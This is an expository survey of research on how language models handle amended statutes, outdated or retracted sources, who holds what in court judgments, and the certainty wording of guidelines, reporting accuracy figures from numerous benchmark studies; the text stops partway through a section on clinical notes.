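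The researchers had already chosen the right document, but most users need the system to find it. Guan and colleagues connected GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 to two sets of search tools for biomedical research, ToolUniverse and Biomni. Changes in accuracy ranged from a loss of 3 percentage points to a gain of 14. The largest gain was on historical questions, where ToolUniverse raised GPT-5's accuracy from 37.7% to 51.9%. On questions about current guidelines, ToolUniverse raised GPT-5's accuracy by 5.6 points, while Biomni lowered it by 3.2.

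In one failure that the researchers examined, the tools found the correct guideline, but a general web search also returned other documents that may have contradicted it, and the model chose the wrong answer. One case cannot show how often this happens, but it does show that a model can have the current version and still answer wrongly when the search also returns other versions.

### Amended statutes: a curated collection against the open web

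Statutes allow a stricter comparison, because each version has a known period in force. Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026), in *Asking For An Old Friend*, wrote 115 questions on German federal law that had changed after 1 November 2024, the knowledge cutoff they set for the test. In one question, a tenant objects to a notice of termination by email in February 2025. Before 1 January 2025 the objection had to be in writing with a handwritten signature, but since then an email has been sufficient.

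A language model drafted the questions from pairs of old and new provisions. Across the whole study, legal experts rejected more than half of the drafts. The researchers tested ChatGPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 from memory, with web search, and with two ways of searching a curated collection of statutes. Another model graded the answers, and its grades agreed well with a legal expert's on a sample of 192. The table gives the percentage of answers that received full marks for the legal conclusion and for using the right version of the law.

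| Source of information | ChatGPT-5.1: conclusion | ChatGPT-5.1: version | Claude Sonnet 3.7: conclusion | Claude Sonnet 3.7: version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory only | 40.0 | 13.9 | 24.3 | 5.2 |
| Web search | 47.0 | 16.5 | 63.5 | 55.7 |
| Curated collection, search by similarity | 83.5 | 74.8 | 87.0 | 70.4 |
| Curated collection, choice from table of contents | 83.5 | 73.0 | 83.5 | 71.3 |

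The models' conclusions look better than they are, because many of the questions have a yes-or-no answer that a model can guess. When answering from memory, neither model received full marks for its legal reasoning on any question. Claude Sonnet 3.7 did at least decline to answer 22 of the 115 questions, while ChatGPT-5.1 declined none.

The curated collection did so well mainly because the system removed the wrong versions before the model saw them. A simple program extracted the date of the events from the question and discarded every version of a provision that was not in force on that date. The model identified the relevant statute, and the system selected provisions from it, either by comparing their text with the question or by letting the model choose from the table of contents. The model then received their full text. The two search methods worked about equally well, but accuracy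 fell substantially when the researchers removed the date filter in a smaller test, which suggests that the filter mattered more than the search method.

Web search has no such filter. A law firm's page from 2023 may explain the old tenancy rule clearly and match the question closely without mentioning that the rule has since changed. Searching was also optional for the models in this test, so they may have answered some questions from memory, which might help explain why ChatGPT-5.1 gained so little from web search.

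Prior and colleagues also asked 113 questions to which an older version of a single provision applied. In one, a police officer orders a blood test for a suspected drunk driver in March 2017 without asking an available judge. That was unlawful then, but a new exception made it lawful from August 2017. Claude Opus 4.5 reached the right conclusion on 35% of these questions from memory, 64% with web search and about 80% with the curated collection. ChatGPT-5.2 did slightly worse with web search (47%) than from memory (50%), but reached 73% with the collection. DeepSeek V3.2 reached only 44% to 50% even with the collection, so a weaker model can still misapply the right text.

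On these historical questions, web search also worked noticeably better for events after October 2014 than for earlier ones. The other methods showed no significant difference between the two periods. The researchers suspect that search engines favour recent pages and so tend to return the current law, even when the question is about an older case.

The comparison somewhat favors the curated collection. The researchers wrote the questions from a database of past versions of German law and appear to have used the same database for retrieval, so it always contained the answer. Each question also included a clear date, which real users often leave out. Even the date of the events does not always determine which version applies. As *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026) points out, new provisions can apply to earlier events, for example to fill a gap in the old law or to better protect someone's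 rights.

Someone also has to build and maintain such a collection. Germany has no public, authoritative, machine-readable database of past consolidated statutes, so Prior and colleagues relied on a private website, buzer.de. Having a language model compile the versions would be risky. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites earlier work in which models applying amendments to a statute produced exactly the right text in 50% of cases with a single amendment and 21% with a chain of amendments.

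### When the search finds the old text

Retrieval can also make a correct answer wrong. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) uses its title to describe cases in which a model answers correctly from memory, then changes its answer after reading an outdated document. The document may have been accurate when it was written. The paper's test, published in September 2026, has 317 positions that later changed: 87 in medicine, 100 in law (including overruled precedents), 60 in software and 70 in the policies of online platforms.

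The researchers first asked each question without a document and kept only the ones the model answered correctly. They then repeated each of these questions with a one-sentence document that gave the old position and its year, and compared the results with those from a document in the same format that gave the current position. This design separates errors caused by the outdated document from errors the model would have made anyway.

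With no instruction to trust the document, the outdated version changed 30% of Llama-3.1-8B's correct medical answers and 37% of Qwen2.5-7B's. With an instruction to follow the document if it conflicted with their prior knowledge, the rates rose to 66% and 75%. The lower figures are the fairer measure of a model's own judgment, because a model that follows such an instruction is doing what the user asked. The higher figures still matter because developers often instruct retrieval systems to rely on the documents they find.

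Across four open models, the rate with the instruction ranged from 17% for software to 91% for medicine, both from Llama-3.1-70B. Larger models were not consistently safer. An April 2026 version of GPT-5.5 answered at least 92% of the questions correctly without documents in every field, but one outdated document overturned 74 of its 83 correct medical answers. The share overturned was smaller in law (12 of 46), software (2 of 18) and platform policy (2 of 15), though these samples are small. GPT-5.5 was the strongest model tested in this section, and these rates may not hold for the stronger models that followed it.

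The matching current documents worked almost perfectly. In medicine, they corrected 97% to 100% of the answers that the open models had got wrong from memory, and made no correct answer wrong. The models could clearly use a document, but they had trouble deciding whether it still applied.

### Dates help less than a statement that the text has expired

Ahmed and colleagues tested whether a document's date solves this problem, using 50 positions for which official sources showed exactly when the old one had stopped applying. They gave the model each old document twice, changing only the date given for the question. The first date fell while the document was still valid, so the old answer was correct. The second fell after the position had changed.

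The researchers measured how much more often the model gave the old answer while it was valid than after it expired. A score of 0 means the date made no difference, and a score of 1 means the model switched correctly every time. In two further versions of the prompt, they stated outright when the old document stopped applying, either in a sentence or in a small table.

| Model | Dates only | End of validity in a sentence | End of validity in a table |
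|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

When the prompt gave only publication dates, even the large models barely distinguished the two situations. One reason is that a publication date does not show when a text expires. A 2015 safety limit may still be in force in 2026, while a notice from last month may already have been replaced. Once the prompt stated the end date, the models only had to compare two dates. The large models did this almost perfectly, but the smaller ones often failed.

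A model may also label a document as outdated when asked about its status, yet still follow it when answering a question. In a separate test, Llama-3.1-8B labelled all 87 outdated medical recommendations as superseded, but it also gave that label to 39 of the 87 current ones. When another prompt presented the outdated recommendations and told the model to follow the document, it failed on 35 of the 53 questions it had answered correctly without a document.

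Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, found a similar effect with corrections to EU law. The EU sometimes publishes a corrigendum, a notice that corrects an error in a published act. The original text remains available, but the corrected wording applies. In October 2026, Gracia asked five models 59 questions about these corrections without giving them any documents. Most answers matched neither version. Of the 127 that matched one, 45% gave the uncorrected version. Only one answer in the whole test was some form of "I don't know."

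Gracia then showed the models both versions side by side and asked which one applied. They chose the corrected text 53% of the time, little better than chance, and naming the act made no difference. The four larger models mostly picked whichever version came second. When each passage carried its date and a label marking it as the original act or the corrigendum, these four chose correctly in 99% to 100% of cases. This test was easy because the label practically gave away the answer. Still, the results suggest that the models could not work out a text's status from its wording but could use a label that stated it. Another AI model made nearly all of the judgments in this study, and Gracia co-founded a company that develops the measurement tool, so the results need independent confirmation.

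### Sorting search results by date

A search system could also use dates to put newer documents first. Ahmed and colleagues tested a scoring rule that combines similarity and recency:

score = 0.5 × similarity to the question + 0.5 × recency + 0.1 if the document contains explicit language about replacing another.

Recency runs from 0 for the oldest document in the collection to 1 for the newest. Suppose the oldest document has a similarity of 0.8 and the newest a similarity of 0.7. Similarity alone would put the old document first. Under the rule, without the bonus, the old document scores 0.40 and the new one 0.85. If someone had swapped the two dates by mistake, the old document would score 0.90 and the new one 0.35.

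With correct dates, the rule lowered the rate of poisoned answers in law and medicine by 4.6 to 10 percentage points for Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4o, but only from 61–70% to 53–61%. Without dates, the rule made little difference, and with wrong dates it never selected the current document.

The newest document is not always in force, either. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026) distinguishes the time when a legal rule has effect from the time when an official system recorded it. A regulation published in March may take effect in July, and the older one applies until then. Always choosing the newest text would give the wrong answer for those four months. The date filter in the German study therefore used each version's period in force.

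### Finding the right version among many

Most of these tests involve one change, but real regulations are often amended many times. TIDE, a test that Sobhani and colleagues published in August 2026, covers such a series of amendments. It has 3,050 questions about 644 customs documents that the government of Bangladesh issued between 1969 and 2025. The documents mix Bangla and English and often contain tables of duty rates, and nearly all of them give dates in two calendars. Two subject experts checked the questions and rated about 95% of them as factually correct.

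Nine models answered from memory, with the documents used to write each question, and with up to ten clauses found by an ordinary search system. An answer that gave the wrong date scored zero if the question turned on a single date, even if its meaning was otherwise right. These are GPT-5.2's scores on five of the eight kinds of task:

| Task | From memory (%) | With search (%) | With the right documents (%) |
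|---|---|---|---|
| Find a value in one named document | 41.8 | 87.7 | 86.6 |
| Give the value in force on a stated date | 46.4 | 66.7 | 75.3 |
| Give the value in force after an interval such as "three years later" | 11.1 | 32.4 | 59.7 |
| Put documents with their dates removed in order | 25.7 | 31.4 | 66.2 |
| Answer correctly when the prompt states a wrong version | 1.8 | 21.5 | 26.7 |

Across all eight tasks, GPT-5.2 averaged 35.4% from memory, 57.1% with search and 68.5% with the right documents, and no other model exceeded 68.5% in any setting. Models found a value in a single document fairly easily once they had the text, but they scored lower when they had to choose among versions. The gap between search and the full documents was largest in the ordering task, because a search that returns only the best-matching clauses can miss some of the amendments in a series. The search system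 ignored dates, so a better one might raise the scores.

The last task is the most worrying for ordinary use, because a person may paste an old rate into a question, believing it still applies. Sobhani and colleagues imitated this by adding a confident but wrong statement to the prompt. In the search setting, they placed the clauses the system had found above the statement and presented them as authoritative, yet the best model answered correctly only 25.1% of the time. With the original source documents, the best score was 27.6%, from Kimi K2.5.

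A related task measured whether models could correct statements in which one detail had been altered, such as a rate, a date or the name of a document. With search, the models recognized on average that 94% of the altered statements were wrong, but identified the altered detail in only 58%. From memory, they recognized 79% as wrong and identified the detail in 19%. A model may therefore correctly warn a user that a rule is outdated but be unable to say what changed.

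### Positions that an institution withdraws

An institution may also withdraw a position without replacing it. According to *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026), the European Association of Urology removed its recommendations for the cancer drug sacituzumab govitecan from its 2025 guideline after the drug's US approval for the type of cancer they covered was withdrawn. In such a case, a model has no new recommendation to learn, only that the old one was removed.

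The closest large tests concern scientific articles that journals have retracted. *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?* (Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues, 2025) examined 217 widely discussed articles. Most had been retracted or withdrawn, and the rest had corrections, replacements or published concerns. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini each title and abstract 30 times and asked it to assess the quality of the research. None of the 6,510 assessments mentioned a retraction, a correction or a relevant error. For 73% of the articles, the model's average rating was between "internationally excellent" and "world leading".

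The timing of the retractions explains little of this, because only eight of the articles first drew serious criticism after the model's knowledge cutoff. For two other articles, the researchers accidentally gave the model the retraction notice instead of the abstract, and it scored both near the lowest possible value. Two cases are weak evidence, but they fit the finding that models respond to a statement of status when the prompt includes one.

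Because the prompt asked about quality, the model might have had information about a retraction without mentioning it. Thelwall and colleagues therefore took 61 claims from retracted articles and asked the model ten times whether each was true. About two-thirds of the answers were at least partly positive. One claim named the earliest known species of cheetah, based on a fossil that turned out to be forged. The journal had retracted the article in 2012, but the model confidently affirmed the claim. Its answers were more cautious on some health claims, including several about COVID-19. A retraction does not by itself make a claim false, so some of the positive answers may have been correct.

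In a follow-up study, *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) gave three open models the titles and abstracts of 161 articles retracted well before the models' cutoffs and asked directly whether each had been retracted. GPT-OSS-120B recognized 18% of the retractions, Gemma 3 27B 16% and DeepSeek R1 70B 12%. The models very rarely flagged any of about 34,000 other articles as retracted, so a "yes" was some evidence of a retraction, but a "no" was almost no evidence that an article still stood. Even when they were right, the models often invented a reason for the retraction. They had no web access, so they could not look up the retraction notices.

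Training text may be part of the problem. Gracia estimated that peS2o, a public collection of scientific papers used to train language models, contains about 12,200 retracted articles, and that for 79% of them nothing in the collection mentions the retraction. Training on it would usually expose a model to the retracted claim but not the notice. Agencies and courts also often publish a withdrawal separately from the original document, so the same could plausibly happen with official positions. The comparison is limited because journals usually retract articles over errors or misconduct, while an agency may withdraw sound advice because circumstances have changed.

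## Tests of who held what in court decisions

A summary can use the current version of the right judgment and still attribute statements in it to the wrong person. In a judgment, a court usually sets out each side's arguments, explains what the lower court decided and quotes earlier cases before it gives its own ruling. Some courts also publish dissenting opinions alongside the judgment. One document can therefore contain several incompatible accounts of the law, all in the same vocabulary.

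Sometimes only a word or two shows whose position a passage states. *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail* (Floro, Dhorasoo and colleagues, 2026) quotes a French judgment on whether a party had waived the right to object that a claim came too late. According to the passage, a waiver cannot be presumed and, if tacit, must come from an unequivocal intent. The sentence begins *Elle conteste* ("She denies") because the court is reporting one party's argument. The rest reads like the court's own statement of the law because it closely follows article 2251 of the French Civil Code.

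Invented cases in court filings have attracted more attention than this kind of error, but a database search can expose them. Someone has to read the judgment to discover that a sentence quoted from it states the losing side's view.

### Cases recalled from memory

*Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024), the first large test, tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and Llama 2 on more than 800,000 questions about US federal cases, without giving them the judgments to read. The questions covered 5,000 cases sampled from each level of the federal courts. There were 14 kinds of question, from whether a case existed to what its central holding was. On the questions that could be checked against legal databases, the share of false answers ranged from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2. These rates are historical, since all four models are long out of date.

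Several of the questions concerned who had decided what. GPT-4, the best of the four overall, gave these shares of false answers:

| Question | Supreme Court (%) | Courts of appeals (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the majority opinion? | 80 | 95 |
| Did the court affirm or reverse the lower court? | 40 | 49 |
| What is the central holding? | at least 60 | at least 83 |
| In what year did the Court overrule the case? | 81 | not asked |
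| What did this judge argue in dissent? (The judge had not dissented.) | 69 | 84 |

Guessing between "affirm" and "reverse" would be wrong about half the time, so GPT-4's answers reflected little knowledge of how the appeals courts had ruled. Dahl and colleagues had no answer key for central holdings, so they asked each question twice and had GPT-4 check whether the answers contradicted each other. At least one of two contradictory answers must be wrong, but the check misses mistakes that a model repeats, so the true error rates were probably higher.

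The question about a nonexistent dissent tests how a model responds when a user misremembers a judge's vote. GPT-4 usually accepted the mistake and described the dissent. Llama 2 almost never accepted it, but often only because it denied that the case or the judge existed.

The models erred more often on lower-court cases than on Supreme Court cases, and more often on obscure Supreme Court cases than on famous ones. For three of the four models, errors fell sharply only among roughly the most prominent tenth of cases. Errors were most common for the Court's oldest and newest decisions and least common for those from 1953 to 1969. The models also credited too many majority opinions to a few justices. PaLM 2 did this most with John McLean, who is better known for his dissents.

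Most of these results fit the evidence that models recall what their training text repeats. The exception is that the models did worst on cases from the federal appeals court for Washington, D.C., even though lawyers generally consider it the most influential of the appeals courts. Dahl and colleagues could not explain this.

### Finding the overruled case in the opinion

*Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (Zhang, Savelka and Ashley, 2025) tested whether a model can work out who decided what when it has the opinion in front of it and does not need to rely on memory. A court overrules an earlier decision when it declares that courts should no longer follow it as binding precedent. The researchers used 236 pairs of US Supreme Court cases, each made up of an overruling decision and the case or cases it overruled. They took the pairs from an official list that includes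 a case only if a majority of the Court explicitly said it was overruling that case, so every answer was in the text.

The answer could still be hard to find because the models received the full text of each overruling decision, with any concurring and dissenting opinions. The median length was 17,607 words, and the longest text had 116,455.

The models answered three questions about each pair. The first was an open question about which case or cases the later decision had overruled, and a model scored only if it named all of them. The other two questions included the names of both cases, and models could answer "true", "false" or "unknown". The second was whether the later case had overruled the earlier one, and the third was whether the earlier case had overruled the later one, which is impossible.

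| Model | Named every overruled case (%) | Confirmed the true overruling (%) | Rejected the impossible one (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.3 | 42.4 | 100 |
| GPT-5 | 71.2 | 75.4 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33.5 | 6.4 | 62.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.1 | 1.3 | 97.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.9 | 11.9 | 92.0 |

GPT-4o graded the open answers, and its grades agreed with a human expert's on 98% of a random sample.

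Wrong answers to the open question followed three patterns. Sometimes a model gave only part of the answer. In *Payne v. Tennessee* (1991), the Court overruled both *South Carolina v. Gathers* and *Booth v. Maryland*, but one answer named only *Gathers*. Sometimes a model confused the overruled case with another case mentioned in the opinion. *Garland v. Washington* (1914) overruled *Crain v. United States*, but one answer gave *Rogers v. Peck*, which the Court had cited for another purpose. Sometimes a model hallucinated, naming a case that did not appear in the opinion. Asked about *Garland*, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite answered *Miles v. Graham*, which was decided in 1925, eleven years after *Garland*.

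Confusion is probably the hardest of these patterns to catch, because a reader who searches the opinion for the named case will find it. The study does not report how often each pattern occurred.

Recognizing the language of overruling is much easier than finding the case it applies to. In *Attribution analysis of legal language as used by LLM* (2025), models did very well at deciding whether a single sentence from an opinion overruled earlier law, but they had first been trained on 2,000 labelled sentences, so the comparison is not exact. A sentence such as "we now overrule that decision" shows that the Court overruled something, but the name of the case may be pages away, among dozens of others.

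The models also did worse on older decisions. GPT-5 named every overruled case in 82% of decisions since 1954, 54% of those from 1882 to 1953, and 35% of those from 1810 to 1881. Gemini 2.5 Pro declined much less, from 75% to 72% to 65%. The oldest group has only 17 decisions, so its figures are rough. Zhang, Savelka and Ashley suspect that the models struggle with older legal language and citation styles. The models may also have already known many of the modern overrulings, which are famous, and relied partly on memory. The study did not separate these explanations, but researchers could do so by asking the same questions without supplying the opinions.

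### Misreading or excessive caution

Low scores on the confirmation question have more than one cause. Gemini 2.5 Pro confirmed only 100 of the 236 overrulings, but it answered "unknown" for 131 and "false" for just 5. On the open question, it correctly named the overruled cases in 173 decisions. So for at least 73 decisions, it answered the open question correctly but did not confirm the same answer when the question supplied the name. This looks more like excessive caution, or sensitivity to the form of the question, than a failure to understand the opinion. Similarly, Gemini 2.5 Flash named the overruled cases in 79 decisions but confirmed only 15.

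GPT-5, by contrast, answered "unknown" only 3 times, but it answered "false" for 55 overrulings that the Court had explicitly announced. When Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a definite answer, it was right 95% of the time, compared with 76% for GPT-5. GPT-5's mistakes are more dangerous for a lawyer checking whether a precedent still stands, because a "false" suggests that an overruled precedent is still good law, while an "unknown" leads the lawyer to check the opinion.

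The very low scores are harder to interpret. Qwen3-235B then ranked among the top three models on a leaderboard for long-document tasks, yet it named the overruled cases in only 5 of 236 decisions. It might have misread the decisions, but a problem with the prompt or the required output format might also explain the low score.

Zhang, Savelka and Ashley conclude that the models rely on shallow rules, such as "an earlier case cannot overrule a later one", and lack deeper legal understanding. The perfect scores on the reversed question show that comparing two dates is enough to pass it. But the right answer to the confirmation question was always "true", so a model that agreed with everything would have scored 100%. The study had no pairs in which the later decision discussed an earlier one at length without overruling it, so we cannot tell how often GPT-5 would report an overruling that never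 happened.

### Treatment short of overruling

Courts rarely overrule precedents. More often, they criticize an earlier decision or distinguish it, which means they find that it does not apply to the facts at hand. Lawyers track this with commercial services called citators, whose editors read new decisions and label how each one treats earlier cases.

Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *Validate Your Authority*, tested four models on labeling legal citations. The 239 citations came from a 2018 study in which the law librarian Paul Hellyer checked the labels of three citators and corrected their mistakes. The models chose from either 16 detailed labels or five broad groups. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best on the broad groups, with 79.1% correct, and GPT-5-mini did best on the detailed labels, with 67.7%.

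These scores are less impressive than they look, because a program that always chose the group "limited or distinguished" would have scored 65%. That group was an acceptable answer for 156 of the 239 citations. The rarer labels matter more to a lawyer. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a different label to 9 of the 30 precedents that later courts had declared or recognized as no longer valid. It correctly labeled only 5 of the 10 neutral citations that a citator had wrongly flagged as negative.

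Some of the errors are debatable. For example, one court described the results of an earlier ruling as "unintended and inequitable" and refused to follow it. A model labelled this as criticism, while the answer key had "not followed". Both labels are reasonable, and Hellyer had accepted more than one label for 46 of the citations. It is also unclear how much text the models had to search, because Demir and Canbaz describe the input as the relevant paragraphs in one place and the full opinion in another.

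One clear mistake concerned *Kail v. Heckler*. The court had corrected a party for reading this precedent too broadly, but a model concluded that the court had narrowed the precedent itself. The court had left *Kail* intact, so a reader of the model's answer would wrongly believe that the law had changed. Demir and Canbaz do not identify which of the four models gave this answer.

### The court or one of the parties

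The French study provides more evidence of this kind of mistake. French courts often apply an article of the Civil Code without citing its number, and Floro and colleagues wanted to find these hidden applications automatically. They took passages of up to two sentences from the part of the judgment where the court gives its reasons. Even this part contained many statements that were not the court's, including parties' claims and clauses from contracts.

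OpenAI's o3, a large reasoning model, screened 40,566 pairs of a passage and an article. It had to decide whether the court was applying the article, and to answer no if in doubt. It accepted 4,206 pairs. Legal experts reviewed 1,015 of these and found that o3 had wrongly accepted 565, or 56%. Its overall error rate was lower because it also correctly rejected many pairs. The experts agreed with all 100 of the rejections they checked.

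The experts also found the task difficult. The first two disagreed on a third of the pairs, and another expert decided those. In 43% of the disputed pairs, that expert concluded that the passage only described facts or reported a party's claims.

Floro and colleagues analysed the errors of a different system in detail. It combined four smaller language models and learned from the experts' labels. Because it was not a chatbot, its mistakes may differ from a chatbot's. It wrongly accepted 66 pairs. In 37, the passage contained the article's language but the court was not applying the article. In another 28, the system had found the right area of law but the wrong rule.

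The argument about a waiver was one of these mistakes. In another, the judge quoted a commercial lease that had copied the Civil Code's list of major repairs almost word for word. The first two experts both saw that the judge was quoting a contract, but the system accepted the passage with an estimated probability of 80%. The system correctly rejected a passage in which an insurer blamed a claimant for his own injury, so it did not mistake every party's argument for the court's.

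The passages were short, which may explain some of the errors, because a phrase such as "the defendant argues that" can come several sentences earlier. The experts could open the whole judgment, but the system could not. The same problem can occur in a retrieval system that cuts documents into short pieces, where even a passage that matches the question perfectly may lack the words that show whose view it is.

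*Hallucination-Free?* (2024) reports that commercial legal research tools with retrieval sometimes failed to distinguish a litigant's arguments from the court's statements. Westlaw's tool also confused the holdings of higher and lower courts, and Lexis+ AI failed to tell trial courts from appeals courts. Both products have probably changed since then.

Newer models still have trouble finding the right statement within an opinion. In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) gave 13 models a legal claim and the text cited to support it. Sometimes the text came from the wrong case, or from the wrong page of the right case. For claims from court opinions, the models caught about 95% to 100% of the wrong cases when they were unrelated, and 74% to 93% when the same opinion had cited them elsewhere. They caught only 37% to 61% of the wrong pages. When they missed one, it was usually because the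 page discussed the same topic. A page that sets out the losing side's argument would often pass such a test too.

### The court or the court below

When a higher court reviews a judgment, it first has to describe that judgment. If the court then rejects it, a summary that mistakes the description for the court's own reasoning will report the opposite of what the court decided.

*TriBench-Ko* (2026), a test based on Korean court decisions, includes a false summary of a 2002 Supreme Court of Korea case. The Court held that a mortgage contract was void because one party had lacked the mental capacity to make it. It rejected the lower court's reasoning and sent the case back. According to the summary, the Court had upheld the lower court and had reduced mental capacity to a fixed IQ threshold. The Korean model A.X-3.1-Light accepted the summary as accurate.

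A.X-3.1-Light's answer is weak evidence that it confused the two courts. The test had 13 models judge whether statements about legal cases were right or wrong, and A.X-3.1-Light answered "yes" to every one. It would have accepted any summary, so its answer doesn't show how it read the judgment.

Two other models made more informative mistakes on the same case. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model that answered "yes" about half the time overall, accepted a summary that gave the right outcome but left out the Supreme Court's disagreement with the lower court and the reason for it. GPT-4o accepted a commentator's opinion, that it would be better to treat the contract as voidable than as void, as a summary of the judgment. The Court had not taken this view.

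Omissions were the hardest category in the test. GPT-5.4, the best model overall, judged only about 58% of the statements in this category correctly, where guessing would get about half. It did far better with fabricated content, at 93%. A model may therefore be fairly good at detecting claims the court never made, but poor at detecting that a summary leaves out something essential, such as the fact that the court was rejecting the reasoning it described.

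Some prompts in the test also pushed the model towards a particular answer. One asked, in Korean, whether the lower court's judgment wasn't more persuasive, then asked whether a summary of the Supreme Court's decision was accurate. The lower court's persuasiveness doesn't affect what the Supreme Court decided. In the part of the test that measured this pressure, GPT-5.4 judged 84% of the statements correctly under both the neutral and the leading wording. The other 16% includes statements it also got wrong under the neutral wording, so the leading wording caused errors on fewer than 16% of the statements.

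### Beyond national courts

All of these tests used decisions of national courts in the United States, France and South Korea. How far the results apply to other institutions depends on how those institutions write.

A model could confuse a reported view with an adopted one wherever an official document describes other people's positions. A regulator may summarize the objections it received to a proposed rule before explaining why it rejected them. IARC's monograph on aspartame records the working group's minority view. Such documents may be harder to interpret than judgments in one respect, because a committee's report may mention a minority in a single sentence and name nobody, while a dissenting judge's opinion usually has a heading with the judge's name.

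The results on overruling transfer less well to other institutions. A court can abandon a precedent in the middle of a long argument, and lawyers may dispute for years how much of the old decision survives. An agency that revises a guideline usually publishes a new version that states what it replaces, so the model has less to interpret, though it must still have the right version. The scores from *Large Legal Fictions* are also specific to US federal courts, and training text includes many of their decisions. Recall could well be worse for a technical committee that few people write about, as it was for the lower courts.

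International courts fall in between. ICJ judgments bind only the parties to the case, so it would seldom make sense to ask which earlier judgment the Court has overruled. But its judgments set out each state's arguments at length, and its judges' separate opinions and dissents often cover the same points as the majority. A useful test would be to give a model passages from all of these without their headings and ask it whether each one states the view of the Court, a single judge or a state. "Unknown" should also be an allowed answer, since the wording alone doesn't show whose view some passages state, such as Judge Skotnikov's without the words "in my view".

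## Tests of whether summaries keep the strength and the speaker of a statement

A summary can use the current text and name the right body but still misreport the position by changing a few words. It might replace "suggests" with "recommends", or state a senator's warning as fact. In a summary of a judgment, such a change can present a party's argument as the court's ruling. In summaries of guidelines and scientific assessments, the more common error is overstating certainty.

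### How institutions grade their statements

Many institutions follow rules when they choose cautious wording. Medical guideline panels, for example, often use GRADE, which rates the certainty of the evidence separately from the strength of a recommendation. *ENGINE*, a paper on how to write guidelines, explains that certainty has four levels (high, moderate, low and very low) and strength has two (strong, and weak or conditional). Low-certainty evidence normally leads to a weak recommendation, but a panel can still make a strong one.

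*World Allergy Organization (WAO) Diagnosis and Rationale for Action against Cow’s Milk*, an allergy guideline, uses "recommends" for a strong recommendation and "suggests" for a conditional one. A strong recommendation means that nearly all fully informed patients would want the treatment. A conditional one means that most would want it but many would not, so doctor and patient may need to discuss it. *Efficacy and Safety of Cannabis Derivates and Their Synthetic Analogs* sets out separate wording for the certainty of evidence. A treatment "reduces" a risk when certainty is high, "probably reduces" it when certainty is moderate, and "may reduce" it when certainty is low. When certainty is very low, the effects are "very uncertain".

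The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, puts a confidence label after many of its statements, such as "(medium confidence)". There are five levels, from very low to very high. Each label reflects the amount and quality of the evidence and how far experts agree.

This invented recommendation shows how much a summary can lose: *For adults over 65 who have fallen twice in the past year, the panel suggests a supervised balance class, which may reduce falls (conditional recommendation, low-certainty evidence).* Each summary below repeats the losses of the one above it and adds another.

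| Summary | What it loses |
|---|---|
| For adults over 65 who have fallen twice in the past year, the panel recommends a supervised balance class, which may reduce falls. | Strength: many informed patients might decline the class, but it now sounds right for nearly everyone |
| For adults over 65 who have fallen twice in the past year, the panel recommends a supervised balance class, which reduces falls. | Certainty of the evidence |
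| The panel recommends balance classes for older people because they reduce falls. | Scope: the age limit, the earlier falls and the supervision |
| Older people should take balance classes because they reduce falls. | Speaker: a panel's advice is now a general truth |

The last version is the easiest to read, and no single step looks like a serious mistake.

### Weak recommendations presented as firm

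Maida, Facciorusso and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Risk of Guideline Overselling and Certainty Inflation in GPT-5 Responses*, using all 59 statements from four European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy (ESGE) guidelines on bowel cancer and the removal of growths in the bowel. They invented a patient for each statement and, in December 2025, asked GPT-5.2 for the most appropriate management under current guidelines.

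Three specialists judged whether the content of each answer agreed with the ESGE statement, and whether the answer's wording suited the strength of the recommendation and the quality of the evidence. For example, "must" was too strong for a weak recommendation. Each score was decided by majority, and the specialists rarely disagreed.

| Type of statement | Number | Content agreed | Wording suitable |
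|---|---|---|---|
| Strong recommendation | 44 | 40 | 38 |
| Weak recommendation | 15 | 14 | 5 |
| High- or moderate-quality evidence | 41 | 38 | 37 |
| Low-quality evidence | 18 | 16 | 8 |

GPT-5.2 was as accurate on the content of weak recommendations as on that of strong ones, but it worded only a third of the weak ones with enough caution. Maida and colleagues report 44 suitably worded answers overall, but in the last column the rows for strength add up to 43 and the rows for evidence to 45. An error of one or two answers would not remove the large differences between the rows.

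The specialists gave a single score for wording, so the results do not show whether the model overstated the recommendation, the evidence or both. A recommendation can be strong even when the evidence for it is weak. In these guidelines, ten of the strong recommendations had only low-quality evidence.

Maida and colleagues then repeated every question with a prompt that told the model to match its wording to the strength of the recommendation and the quality of the evidence. The number of suitably worded answers rose from 44 to 56. The model might have recalled the grades, or it might have hedged more. Hedging every answer would have understated the strong recommendations, but the specialists accepted the wording for at least 41 of the 44 strong recommendations. This suggests that the model did not hedge everything, although the specialists were mainly looking for wording that was too firm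 and may have missed some that was too weak.

This was a small study of one model, now several versions old, with one answer per question. The invented patients were also simpler than real ones.

### The loss also happens with the source in front of the model

Maida and colleagues did not supply the guidelines, so GPT-5.2 may not have retained how cautious they were. In *Possible or Definite?*, Du, Lu and Qu (2026) avoided this problem by giving three models the text to summarize. They used 1,200 hospital notes and pathology reports, in which a rule-based program had marked 9,184 phrases such as "possible pneumonia". About a third were firm denials, such as "no evidence of" a condition. The rest expressed some doubt or named something that doctors still had to check.

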